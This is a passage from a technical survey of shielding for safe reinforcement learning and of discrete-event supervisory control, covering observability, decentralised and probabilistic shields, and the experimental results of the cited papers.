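A shield can guard against such an adversary by keeping the agent in states from which it can force success. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) compute such shields from *GR(1)* specifications in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. A GR(1) specification requires the system to obey its rules and meet its goals again and again if the environment obeys certain rules and keeps making certain conditions true. Solving the resulting game takes polynomial time in the number of states, whereas synthesis from arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic can take doubly exponential time.

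The shield permits every action that obeys the safety rules and keeps the agent in the winning region, where the agent has a strategy that achieves its goals as long as the environment satisfies the assumptions. Staying in this region is a stronger condition than nonblocking, which only requires that the goal can be reached if the environment cooperates. But the agent does not have to follow the winning strategy. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that their shield keeps liveness achievable without enforcing it. In the plant with *a* and *b*, the shield would allow *a* to repeat forever.

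One of their test problems is a pump that removes water from a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because pumping could cause an explosion. A fixed controller might pump only when the water is high, but the shield also permits pumping at other times if there is no methane, so an agent can learn to pump when electricity is cheap.

The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two requirements contradict each other. The system then pauses the agent and weakens its assumptions to fit what it observed. If no controller can meet the goals under the new assumptions, it weakens the goals too, and then computes a new shield. In tests on the pump and the Atari game *Seaquest*, Georgescu and colleagues report near-optimal rewards and full compliance with the logical rules, while fixed controllers often earned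 far less. Because the method can keep goals achievable by weakening them, a designer would need to check which goals remain after a repair.

### Shields that enforce goals

*Follow the STARs* goes further and changes the agent's choices until it reaches the goal. Its shields use *strategy templates*, which describe infinitely many winning strategies at once by placing three kinds of condition on actions:

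- The agent never takes an unsafe action.
- It takes a "co-live" action only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to the states where a "live group" of actions is available, it keeps taking actions from that group.

For the plant with *a* and *b*, the template needs only a live group that contains *b*. Every supervisor S<sub>n</sub> satisfies this template, so the designer can compute it without choosing n.

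The shield still has to act at some definite time. It counts how often the agent has visited the states of a live group since it last took one of the group's actions. If this count is k and the agent's policy gives a live action the probability μ, the shield changes the action's weight to

μ + γk,

where γ is a positive number that the user can adjust at any time. It lowers the weight of a co-live action in a similar way each time the agent takes it, and sets the weight of unsafe actions to zero. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

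For example, suppose the policy chooses *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1, and the threshold θ is 0.05. After k repetitions of *a*, the probability of choosing it again is 0.9/(1 + γk). When this probability falls to θ, the shield removes *a*.

| γ | Chance of at least ten repetitions of *a* | Most repetitions possible |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 35% | No limit |
| 0.01 | 23% | 1,700 |
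| 0.1 | 1% | 170 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 17 |

Each setting therefore imposes a limit, just as S<sub>n</sub> does, though the agent will usually do *b* long before reaching it. A smaller γ gives the agent more freedom, but there is no smallest positive γ, so there is still no maximally permissive solution. However, the shield lets the user adjust the limit while the system runs. For example, a robot could follow its learned policy closely while its battery is full, and head for the charging station more urgently as the battery runs down.

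The lack of a best solution also changes what minimal interference can mean. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof for safety shields relies on every forbidden action being able to lead to a violation within finitely many steps, which no single *a* can do. *Follow the STARs* instead proves that the shield can interfere as little as the user likes over any fixed period. For any length and any tolerance, some γ and θ ensure that the shield lowers the probability of each history of that length that can still lead to success by no more than the tolerance.

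For an agent that discounts later rewards, the loss of reward caused by the shield can therefore be arbitrarily small if the goal is achievable from every state, because the shield can delay most of its interference until the rewards hardly count. For an agent that maximises its average reward over time, the loss can be arbitrarily small if the agent can get from any state in the winning region to any other, because it can then visit the goal rarely and collect rewards the rest of the time.

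These guarantees require a correct graph of the possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities. The policy must also give every action a nonzero probability, which a user can ensure by adding a small probability to each.

Templates for several goals can conflict, just as supervisors can, but an existing algorithm combines them into a single template without conflicts. This allows a user to add a goal while the robot is running, as long as the robot is in a state from which it can achieve all the goals. Many robots can retrace their path from any safe position. For these robots, a new goal does not reduce the set of states from which all the goals are achievable, but a new safety rule can, for instance by closing the robot's only way back.

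## What can be enforced when each controller sees only part of the system?

The theorems so far assume that the supervisor observes every event. In practice, a railway junction may have no sensor, and a robot may see only the cells next to it. A supervisor that misses events cannot tell some situations apart, so it has to treat them alike even when the rule requires otherwise.

### Histories that look alike

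Ramadge and Wonham model a supervisor's limited view with a *projection* P, which deletes the events the supervisor does not observe. If it does not observe *a*, then P(*a b a*) = *b*. A projection can also give two events the same label, so that the supervisor observes that one of them has occurred but not which. If P(s) = P(s′), the supervisor cannot distinguish the strings s and s′, so it must permit the same events after both.

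A prefix-closed specification K is *observable* if this restriction never matters. Formally, there must be no look-alike strings s and s′ in K and no event σ such that

sσ ∈ K, but s′σ ∈ L and s′σ ∉ K.

In such a case, the supervisor could not decide correctly about σ, because permitting it after s′ would break the rule and forbidding it after s would remove behaviour that K includes.

For a nonempty, prefix-closed K, a supervisor with this limited view can achieve exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. One such supervisor permits every uncontrollable event, and permits a controllable event if at least one string in K that matches its observations stays in K when the event is appended. Because K is observable, every other matching string in K also stays in K when the event is appended, provided the plant can produce the event after that string.

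The supervisor does not need to determine the plant's state if the same control actions are correct in every state the plant might be in. For example, it does not need to locate a train if the same signals are correct wherever the train might be.

### Two events and no best supervisor

Suppose a plant can produce *a*, *b*, or *a* followed by *b*, and then stops. The supervisor can forbid both events but does not observe *a*. The designer forbids only the sequence *a b*, so K = {ε, *a*, *b*}. K is controllable but not observable, because the supervisor cannot tell ε from *a*, and K allows *b* after ε but not after *a*.

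The supervisor can prevent *a b* either by forbidding *a*, which leaves {ε, *b*}, or by forbidding *b*, which leaves {ε, *a*}. Each choice is maximal, because adding the one missing string gives K, which no supervisor with these observations can achieve. Neither contains the other, so there is no least restrictive supervisor. Their union is K, so the union of observable languages, unlike that of controllable ones, may not be observable.

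Settling for any maximal solution is little help, according to Wonham and colleagues, because a designer would generally have no idea where to look for one.

### Normality and its price

A stronger condition restores a single best answer. A prefix-closed language K is *normal* if

K = L ∩ P⁻¹(P(K)),

where P⁻¹(P(K)) is the set of all strings that look like some string in K. In other words, if K contains a string, it also contains every look-alike that the plant can produce. The supervisor can then determine from its observations alone whether the plant is still inside K. Every normal language is observable, and the union of normal languages is normal, so every specification has a largest part that is both controllable and normal.

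In the two-event example, the largest normal part is {ε, *a*}. The alternative {ε, *b*} is not normal, because it contains ε but not *a*, which looks the same to the supervisor. A normal solution never relies on forbidding an event that the supervisor does not observe. This can be far too restrictive. If a plant can produce only an unobserved event *a*, and the designer forbids it, the supervisor can comply by forbidding *a*, but the largest normal part is empty.

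Ramadge and Wonham illustrate normality with two vehicles that travel from station A to station B along a one-way track with four sections. The vehicles must never be in the same section. Traffic lights control entry to sections 1, 2 and 4, but nothing can stop a vehicle from entering section 3 or station B. Detectors register every move except the one from section 1 to section 2.

The vehicles have 36 joint positions. A supervisor that observed every move could allow 30 of them. It would have to prevent the four in which the vehicles share a section. It would also have to prevent the two in which one vehicle is in section 3 and the other in section 2, because the vehicle behind could then run into the one ahead.

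The largest normal solution keeps only 26 positions. The second vehicle has to wait at station A until the first enters section 4. If it could enter section 1 while the first was still in section 3, a normal specification would also have to include the move into section 2, because no detector registers that move. The vehicles could then collide.

The normal solution never uses the light at section 2. A supervisor that uses it can let the second vehicle into section 1 as soon as the first reaches section 3, then keep the light red until the first reaches section 4. It needs no detector at section 2, because a vehicle cannot pass the red light. It cannot let the second vehicle in any earlier, because it cannot detect whether the first has left section 1.

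| Condition on the solution | Joint positions kept | When the second vehicle may enter section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable, with every move observed | 30 | When the first is in section 2 |
| Controllable and observable | 28 | When the first is in section 3 |
| Controllable and normal | 26 | When the first is in section 4 |

If the supervisor observes every event that it can forbid, every controllable and observable language is also normal, so requiring normality excludes none of them. To see why, take a string s in K and a look-alike s′ that the plant can produce, and follow s′ one event at a time. If the supervisor does not observe the next event, that event is uncontrollable, so controllability keeps the string in K. If it does observe the event, the same event occurs at the matching point of s, where K allows it, so observability keeps the string in K. Therefore, s′ is in K.

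For other cases, Wonham and colleagues recommend *relative observability*, which Cai, Zhang and Wonham introduced in 2015. This condition is weaker than normality but stronger than observability. It guarantees a largest solution and lets the supervisor forbid events that it does not observe.

A supervisor can also be hard to compute. Wonham and colleagues credit Tsitsiklis (1989) and Rudie and Wonham (1990) with showing that a computer can check in polynomial time whether a language is observable. But Tsitsiklis also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can construct the supervisor, even for an observable language. The supervisor may have to track which states fit its observations, and a plant with n states has 2<sup>n</sup> sets of states. Finding the largest normal part also takes exponential time in the worst case, though it is often feasible in practice.

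### Several supervisors with different views

Large systems often have several supervisors, each of which observes some events and controls some events. In the basic arrangement, a controllable event can happen only if every supervisor that controls it permits it.

Suppose that two supervisors can each stop a pump from starting, and each observes only one of two valves. They can enforce the rule "the pump must not start if either valve is open", because each forbids the start when its own valve is open. They cannot enforce the rule "the pump must not start if both valves are open" without also preventing starts that the rule allows. When both valves are open, each supervisor observes only that its own valve is open, so it cannot rule out that the other is closed and the start is allowed. A single supervisor that observed both valves could enforce either rule exactly.

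The general condition is that whenever the rule forbids a controllable event, at least one supervisor that controls the event can tell that the event must be forbidden. More precisely, suppose the plant can produce a controllable event σ after a string s in K, but sσ is not in K. Then there must be a supervisor that controls σ and for which no string s′ in K that looks the same as s has s′σ in K. Ramadge and Wonham's survey states that separate supervisors can achieve a nonempty, prefix-closed K if and only if K is controllable and meets this condition. Rudie and Wonham (1992) called the condition *co-observability*.

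The condition depends on how the system combines the supervisors' decisions. If the pump can start when at least one supervisor permits it, the two supervisors can enforce the second valve rule but not the first. Each permits the start when its own valve is closed, so the pump stays off only when both are open.

Co-observability has the same drawbacks as observability. Wonham and colleagues report that checking it takes polynomial time, but that a best solution may not exist and no polynomial-time algorithm can construct the supervisors.

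### What no algorithm can decide

With several observers, some questions become *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. In 2004, Stavros Tripakis studied one such question, whether K is *jointly observable*. Each observer records the events it sees, and afterwards someone compares the complete records. K is jointly observable if that person can always tell from the records whether the plant's string was in K. For example, if one observer sees only *a* and another only *b*, then *a b* and *b a* leave the same records, so no one can tell from them whether the plant obeyed a rule about the order of *a* and *b*.

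If finite automata describe both K and the plant, an algorithm can decide whether K is jointly observable with one observer, but Tripakis proved that no algorithm can decide this for two or more observers.

Tripakis also proved that a related control problem is undecidable, and John Thistle published a further undecidability result for decentralised supervision in 2005. Control engineers usually cite these papers for the problem of deciding, given a plant and a specification, whether there are supervisors that cannot communicate but still keep the plant inside the specification and nonblocking. Without the nonblocking requirement, this problem would be as trivial as it is for a single supervisor.

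This is consistent with the polynomial-time check for co-observability, because the check concerns one given behaviour that the supervisors must achieve exactly, while the undecidable problem is whether any acceptable behaviour exists inside the specification. According to Wonham and colleagues, Tripakis proved that the general problem is also undecidable when the supervisors exchange messages that arrive with a delay, whether or not the delay has a limit.

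### Shields for one agent with a limited view

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents shields for agents that cannot always determine the state of their environment from what they observe. The shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of states that fit the agent's past observations and actions. After each action, it collects all the states that could follow from the current set and keeps those that fit the new observation. It permits an action only if every belief support that could result is winning, which means the agent still has a strategy that avoids all bad states and reaches its goal with probability 1. Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

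A shield can forbid only the agent's own actions, and it observes all of them. The problem in the two-event example therefore does not arise, and a least restrictive shield exists for any safety rule. The wind may move a drone without the shield observing it, but the shield could not have forbidden that anyway.

Computing a policy is still hard. Carr and colleagues note that finding a policy that maximises reward is undecidable in general for such environments. Finding one that is certain to avoid the bad states and reach the goal is decidable but EXPTIME-complete, so some cases take exponential time. They take these results from research on planning and automata, and cite no work on supervisory control.

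Carr and colleagues ran experiments on six small grid tasks, such as evading a faster robot with a limited field of view. The table gives the number of safety violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
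| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the belief support without a shield was not enough to keep it safe, because the belief support shows where the agent might be now but not which actions will leave it without a safe option later. The shield also helped agents find rewards. In a maze with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one.

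In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (2025), Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu divide the environment into parts and compute a shield for each, to make shield synthesis feasible for larger environments. The agent may take an action only if every relevant shield permits it.

| Task | States in the whole model | Time for one shield | States in the largest part | Time for separate shields |
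|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 second | 26 | 2 seconds |
| Maze, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 101 | 1,504 seconds |
| Maze, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 seconds |
| Intercepting a robot, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 seconds | 4,705 | 450 seconds |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 seconds |

The maze has only 257 states, but computing its single shield took almost two hours, because the time depends more on the number of belief supports than on the number of states. Carr and colleagues describe the gain from splitting the shield as two orders of magnitude, but their state counts suggest a smaller gain. The largest model with a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest listed model with separate shields has about five times as many.

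The combined shield provably never lets the agent enter a forbidden state. But the proof does not show that the separate shields always allow at least one action in common, so they could conflict as the water tank's separate shields do. This could happen when the agent might be in either of two parts of the maze and each part's shield requires a different move.

### Shields for several agents

When several agents act at once, one agent's action may be safe only if another agent cooperates. The simplest solution is a central shield that checks all the actions together, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also proposed *factored shields* in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). Each factored shield covers one region, whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross a border only if the shields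 on both sides allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is and receives a penalty.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents can get stuck at these borders because the shields do not share information and may reject safe moves. The shields it proposes merge when agents come close to each other.

Both kinds of shield need communication while the agents act. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement by splitting a central shield into one list of actions per agent. The method starts from a joint action known to be safe and adds actions to each agent's list as long as every combination of listed actions remains safe. This lets the agents choose independently. In several tasks, they performed about as well as agents with a central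 shield.

But splitting a shield between agents can rule out useful behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. The team then can't choose (1, 0), even though it is safe and may earn the highest reward.

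Melcer and colleagues' method can do better here by giving agent 1 both actions and agent 2 only 0, or the other way round. Both solutions are maximal, but combining them would allow (1, 1). As in the two-event example, no least restrictive pair of lists exists, because neither agent observes the other's choice before making its own, even if both see the whole environment.

Someone therefore has to decide which agent gets more freedom. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt et al., 2024) puts the agents in order, and each may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. Adalat and colleagues instead use *contracts*, which give every agent a local rule that the others may rely on. For example, if agent 2's rule is always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. The rules can depend on each other because the method checks the whole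 contract at once.

In one test environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The third agent must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without a guarantee that the others will stay on their plates, its shield must allow for the possibility that they leave, so it never lets the agent enter a doorway. If a contract keeps them there, the agent can cross.

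Adalat and colleagues compute a collection of safe contracts before training. A selection algorithm then tries them and favours those that earn the team more reward, switching only between episodes so that the agents stay safe throughout. This is a practical answer to Wonham and colleagues' complaint about maximal solutions, because learning provides a reason to prefer one over another. If some contract in the collection permits the best safe policy, the agents can in principle reach the best safe reward, but the selection algorithm is not guaranteed to settle on that contract.

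### Agents that see different things

The 2022 method of Melcer and colleagues requires all agents to observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this assumption. An agent's list of allowed actions must then be the same in all situations it cannot tell apart, which is the requirement behind co-observability.

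*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) also gives each agent's shield a memory. Each shield tracks every situation that fits its agent's observations and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. This works even for two agents that observe nothing, as long as both start from a known position and follow a plan the designer wrote in advance. If a shield finds no action that is safe in every possible situation, it reports a failure.

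The shields were tested on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where agents chose at random among the permitted actions. Without shields, two agents collided in 73% of runs and three agents in 97%. With shields, there were no collisions, but how often the agents reached their targets depended on how far they could see.

| Agents | Viewing radius | Runs with a shield failure | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
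|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 cells | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2.2% | 53.3% |

A more cautious shield never failed, but it mostly kept the agents in place, so they reached their targets in at most 5.5% of these runs.

Yang and Yoshida cite no work on supervisory control. Könighofer and colleagues mention that most verification problems are undecidable in a distributed setting, but give no source. Melcer's group has a direct link to the older theory through its member Stavros Tripakis, who proved the 2004 undecidability results. Melcer has cited that work when presenting the shields.

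All these methods avoid undecidability by solving a narrower problem. Melcer and colleagues start from a given central shield and look for lists of actions that stay within it. Yang and Yoshida rely on the designer to describe the safe behaviour. Adalat and colleagues search a finite set of short local rules. If none of the resulting contracts passes the safety check, their algorithm reports failure, although a safe combination of shields may exist outside that set.

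## What changes when safety is a probability or the model is wrong?

A worst-case shield treats rare and common events alike. Suppose a drone's position sensor fails about once in a million steps, and any failure may cause a crash. If the designer leaves the failure out of the model, the shield gives no protection against it. If the designer includes it, the environment in the safety game can make the sensor fail at every step, so every state in the air may be losing, in which case no action is safe. In their 2025 review article, Könighofer and colleagues suggest instead giving such failures a probability and keeping the overall risk low.

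### Limiting the risk of each action

A *probabilistic shield* has two settings, a number of steps h and a highest acceptable risk ε. Let x<sub>h</sub>(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s, if the agent acts as safely as it can. For an unsafe state this is 1. For any other state, x<sub>0</sub>(s) = 0 and

x<sub>h</sub>(s) = min<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) x<sub>h−1</sub>(s′),

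where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is the risk of action a, and the shield allows a if this risk is at most ε. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and h.

For example, suppose "north" pushes a drone into a wall with probability 0.02 and otherwise takes it to a cell from which the lowest achievable risk is 0.01. The risk of "north" is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03. A shield with ε = 0.05 allows it, while a worst-case shield would forbid it.

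The limit on the number of steps matters because small risks add up. A failure with probability 0.001 per step has a 63% chance of happening within 1,000 steps and will almost certainly happen eventually. Without a limit, the shield would be nearly as strict as a worst-case one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the limit, h, to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

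### Four risky steps

Könighofer and colleagues use an example to show a weakness of this definition. An agent passes through four states in a row. In each state, action A always moves the agent on safely, while action B moves it on with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over all four steps must not exceed 0.1, so the agent can take B at most once.

In the first state, the shield allows B because the agent can still take A three times afterwards and keep the total risk at 0.1. In the second state, the shield makes the same calculation and allows B again, whatever the agent did before. An agent that takes B every time therefore passes the shield's test at every step but fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, which is more than three times the limit.

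Forbidding B altogether would solve the problem here, but in other systems a shield this strict can forbid every action even though safe policies exist.

Another solution is for the shield to keep a record of past risks and forbid B once the agent has taken it. Könighofer and colleagues object that this restricts an agent because of a danger it has already survived, even though it is now in the same position as an agent that took A. But if the designer wants at most one mission in ten to fail, the risks that agents survive have to count, because other agents taking the same risks do not survive. Könighofer and colleagues choose the shield that ignores past risks, and accept that it does not guarantee the overall limit.

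### A drone in the wind

Such a shield can still be useful. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package among buildings, on a grid where each cell had its own wind direction. At each step, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead.

| Shield | Path the drone learned |
|---|---|
| None | The shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of a crash |
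| ε = 0.05 or ε = 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls |
| ε = 0 | The long way around a building |

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. The thresholds do not limit the risk of a whole flight to 3% or 5%, because the shield restarts its calculation at every step, as in the four-step example.

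### Why safe behaviours no longer combine

Remembering past risk does not restore the classical guarantees. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove this with a small example. Chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one that always fails. The total probability of failure must not exceed 0.5.

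A policy that takes the risk only on the left, or only on the right, fails half the time, which is acceptable. A shield that allows both policies has to allow the risky action on both sides, because its decision depends only on which side the agent is on, not on what the agent would have done on the other. The shield therefore also allows an agent to take the risk on both sides, and that agent always fails. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system in which no shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy.

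The classical proof that a maximally permissive supervisor exists relies on combining correct supervisors. The combination is correct because the rule applies to each string of events separately, and the combination allows only strings that at least one correct supervisor allows. But a limit on probability applies to all possible strings together, so two behaviours can each stay within the limit while their combination exceeds it.

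What remains is a collection of maximal solutions, as for supervisors that do not observe every event. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe, and prove that a saturated shield always exists. In the left-right example there are infinitely many. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can let the agent take the risk with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The probability of failure is then at most

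0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Heck and colleagues also describe two shields that are easier to compute. An *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the states that chance did not lead it to. It allows every safe policy, but in the left-right example it also allows the policy that always fails. A *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in those states. It is always safe, but in this example it forbids the risky action on both sides.

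### The cost of remembering

Computer scientists had already studied controllers that allow several actions and still respect an overall limit on risk. *Permissive controller synthesis* looks for a set of allowed actions in each state so that every policy that stays within these sets meets the limit. It also assigns a penalty to each action it blocks. In the four-step example, such a controller can allow B in any one of the four states, and the penalties determine which.

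*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger and colleagues, 2015) proves that the problem is NP-hard. A best solution exists if the controller must choose its sets of actions deterministically, because there are only finitely many candidates. If the controller may choose them at random, a best solution may not exist under one of the two penalty schemes the paper studies.

Heck and colleagues build a shield from examples of an agent's chosen actions, which avoids the search for a best solution. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's choices, adding one at a time and keeping it only if even the most dangerous policy the shield now allows stays within the limit. The result approaches a saturated shield, but which one depends on the order of the log.

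The method also works while the agent is running, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. In the left-right example, a shield that updated itself during an episode would allow the risk on whichever side the agent had reached. An agent that took the risk whenever the shield allowed it would then always fail, even though each version of the shield would be safe on its own.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on agents that had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. For comparison, they used a worst-case shield and a shield that blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a fixed amount. The percentages in brackets are the share of the agent's actions that each shield allowed.

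| Task | Risk limit | Risk without a shield | Worst-case shield | Fixed amount per action | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.1 (20%) |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.05 (85%) |
| Drone, small grid | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.2 (66%) |
| Drone, large grid | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.2 (74%) |

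The shield with a fixed amount per action often behaved like either a worst-case shield or no shield at all. On the large grid, it kept the risk within the limit and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed this result. The same type of shield exceeded the limit in two of the other tasks.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

The agent itself can help to resolve the left-right problem by stating in advance where it wants to take its risks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to each state, which works as a risk budget. When the agent chooses an action a, it also chooses a budget q(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

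Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q,

and no budget is lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. An unsafe state therefore always has a budget of 1.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it takes B, the unsafe state uses up 0.1 × 1, so the budget for the next state must be 0 and the agent cannot take B again. If it takes A, it can keep all 0.1 for later. In the left-right example, the two budgets can total at most 1, and the agent can put all of it on one side or divide it.

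Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions using only the current state and budget respects the overall limit. They also show that the agent can come as close as desired to the best safe policy if the shield estimates the lowest achievable risk accurately enough. These results are consistent with the impossibility proof because the shield receives more information. In the left-right example, the agent must divide its budget between the two sides before it knows which one it will reach, so the shield also receives information about what the agent may do on the other side.

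The risk estimates must never be too low, or the agent could receive a budget it cannot keep to. Standard value iteration, which repeats the recursion for x<sub>h</sub> until the numbers hardly change, approaches the true risk from below. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use newer versions that also provide an upper bound.

The method requires knowing the probabilities that affect safety. *ProSh* (2025) replaces this knowledge with a *critic*, a learned estimate of future risk, and gives the agent a risk budget. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is, and the theoretical results focus on environments without randomness.

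### Supervisors for random plants

Control engineers have also added probabilities to supervisory control, in several versions that Oura and colleagues describe in their overview of earlier work. In one, the specification gives the probabilities with which the supervised plant should produce its strings, and a theorem states exactly when a supervisor can achieve them. In another, the specification gives lower and upper bounds on these probabilities. If no supervisor can meet a specification, a third method finds the closest one that a supervisor can achieve. Another version covers supervisors that do not observe every event.

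These theories have a different goal from probabilistic shielding. A shield limits the total probability of all the bad strings and leaves everything else to the agent. A supervisor that must achieve exact probabilities leaves a learning agent almost nothing to decide. The version with bounds leaves the agent some choice, but the designer must still be able to specify how likely the various strings should be.

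Oura and colleagues' own method sets no limit on risk, but looks for the supervisor with the highest probability of satisfying the rule.

In their model, forbidding an event can also make a random plant more dangerous. In most states of one of their examples, all the permitted events are equally likely. Suppose one of these states has two controllable moves and an uncontrollable error. If the supervisor permits both moves, the error happens next with probability 1/3. If it forbids one of them, the probability rises to 1/2, and if it forbids both, the error is certain. Forbidding every controllable event, which is always the safest choice in the classical theory, can therefore be the most dangerous one here.

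The problem does not arise in a Markov decision process, where forbidding some actions leaves the transition probabilities of the others unchanged.

### Shields computed on the fly

A probabilistic shield that looks only a few steps ahead does not need to analyse every state in advance. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing the shield while the agent runs. For example, a robot in a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the next junction. Meanwhile, the shield can calculate the risk of each action there for every position other robots might have reached by then.

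In an extended study, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), the same group tested the idea on a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield had to keep the agent's snake from colliding with itself or its opponent. Looking ahead up to 17 steps never took more than a second. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps and averaged more than ten seconds for nearly 30 steps. The group compares this with an earlier shield for a similar game, which took about six hours to compute in advance for only 10 steps.

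The shield needs a model of how likely the opponent is to make each move. Its computation has no guaranteed time limit, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield has not finished. Because the shield looks only a limited distance ahead, the agent can still reach a state in which every action is dangerous.

To make sure that at least one action is always available, the shield can compare each action with the safest one. It then allows an action if

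δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. But if some action has no risk at all, the shield forbids every action that has any. Heck and colleagues found that this kind of shield behaved exactly like a worst-case shield in their tests, because it was always possible to avoid all risk from the start.

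The Snake study also tested agents without the shield after training. One set of agents received rewards that encouraged them to cut off the opponent, which is a risky way to win. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

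With the shield in place, all the agents performed about equally well. Without it, the agent that had trained unshielded did best, because it had learned to avoid collisions itself. The penalties helped but did not make up the whole difference. The researchers suspect that an agent learns less from a penalty for an action that might cause a crash several moves later than from the crash itself.

### Learning the model during training

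The guarantees of supervisors and shields hold only if the model is right. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, a shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision" in the model, but cannot make sure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle.

A worst-case shield only needs a model that includes everything that can happen, but a probabilistic shield also needs the model's probabilities to be correct. If action B in the four-step example actually fails with probability 0.2, taking it even once exceeds the limit of 0.1.

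When no model is available, an algorithm can learn one during training. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build an automaton from the agent's experience and regularly compute a new worst-case shield from it. The algorithm merges situations that have so far led to the same results, so the shield can forbid an action before the agent has tried it in a given situation, if the action was unsafe in a similar one.

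At first, the automaton contains very little. A normal shield would forbid every action with unknown consequences, so the agent could never explore. Waga and colleagues therefore treat unknown consequences as safe, the opposite of the conservative abstraction in the 2017 shields. As a result, the agent has to make mistakes before the shield can prevent them. The shield guarantees safety only once the automaton covers everything the real system can do. The method also assumes that the moves of the agent and the environment together fully determine what happens next.

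Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each. It reduced the number of episodes with unwanted behaviour in every task, by about 77% in a car-racing game but only from 6,996 to 5,623 in a grid world with a second robot. In that grid world, 73% of the final agents' episodes were safe, compared with 80% for agents trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues think the shield sometimes blocked useful exploration because it wrongly treated two situations as alike.

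### Allowing for errors in the probabilities

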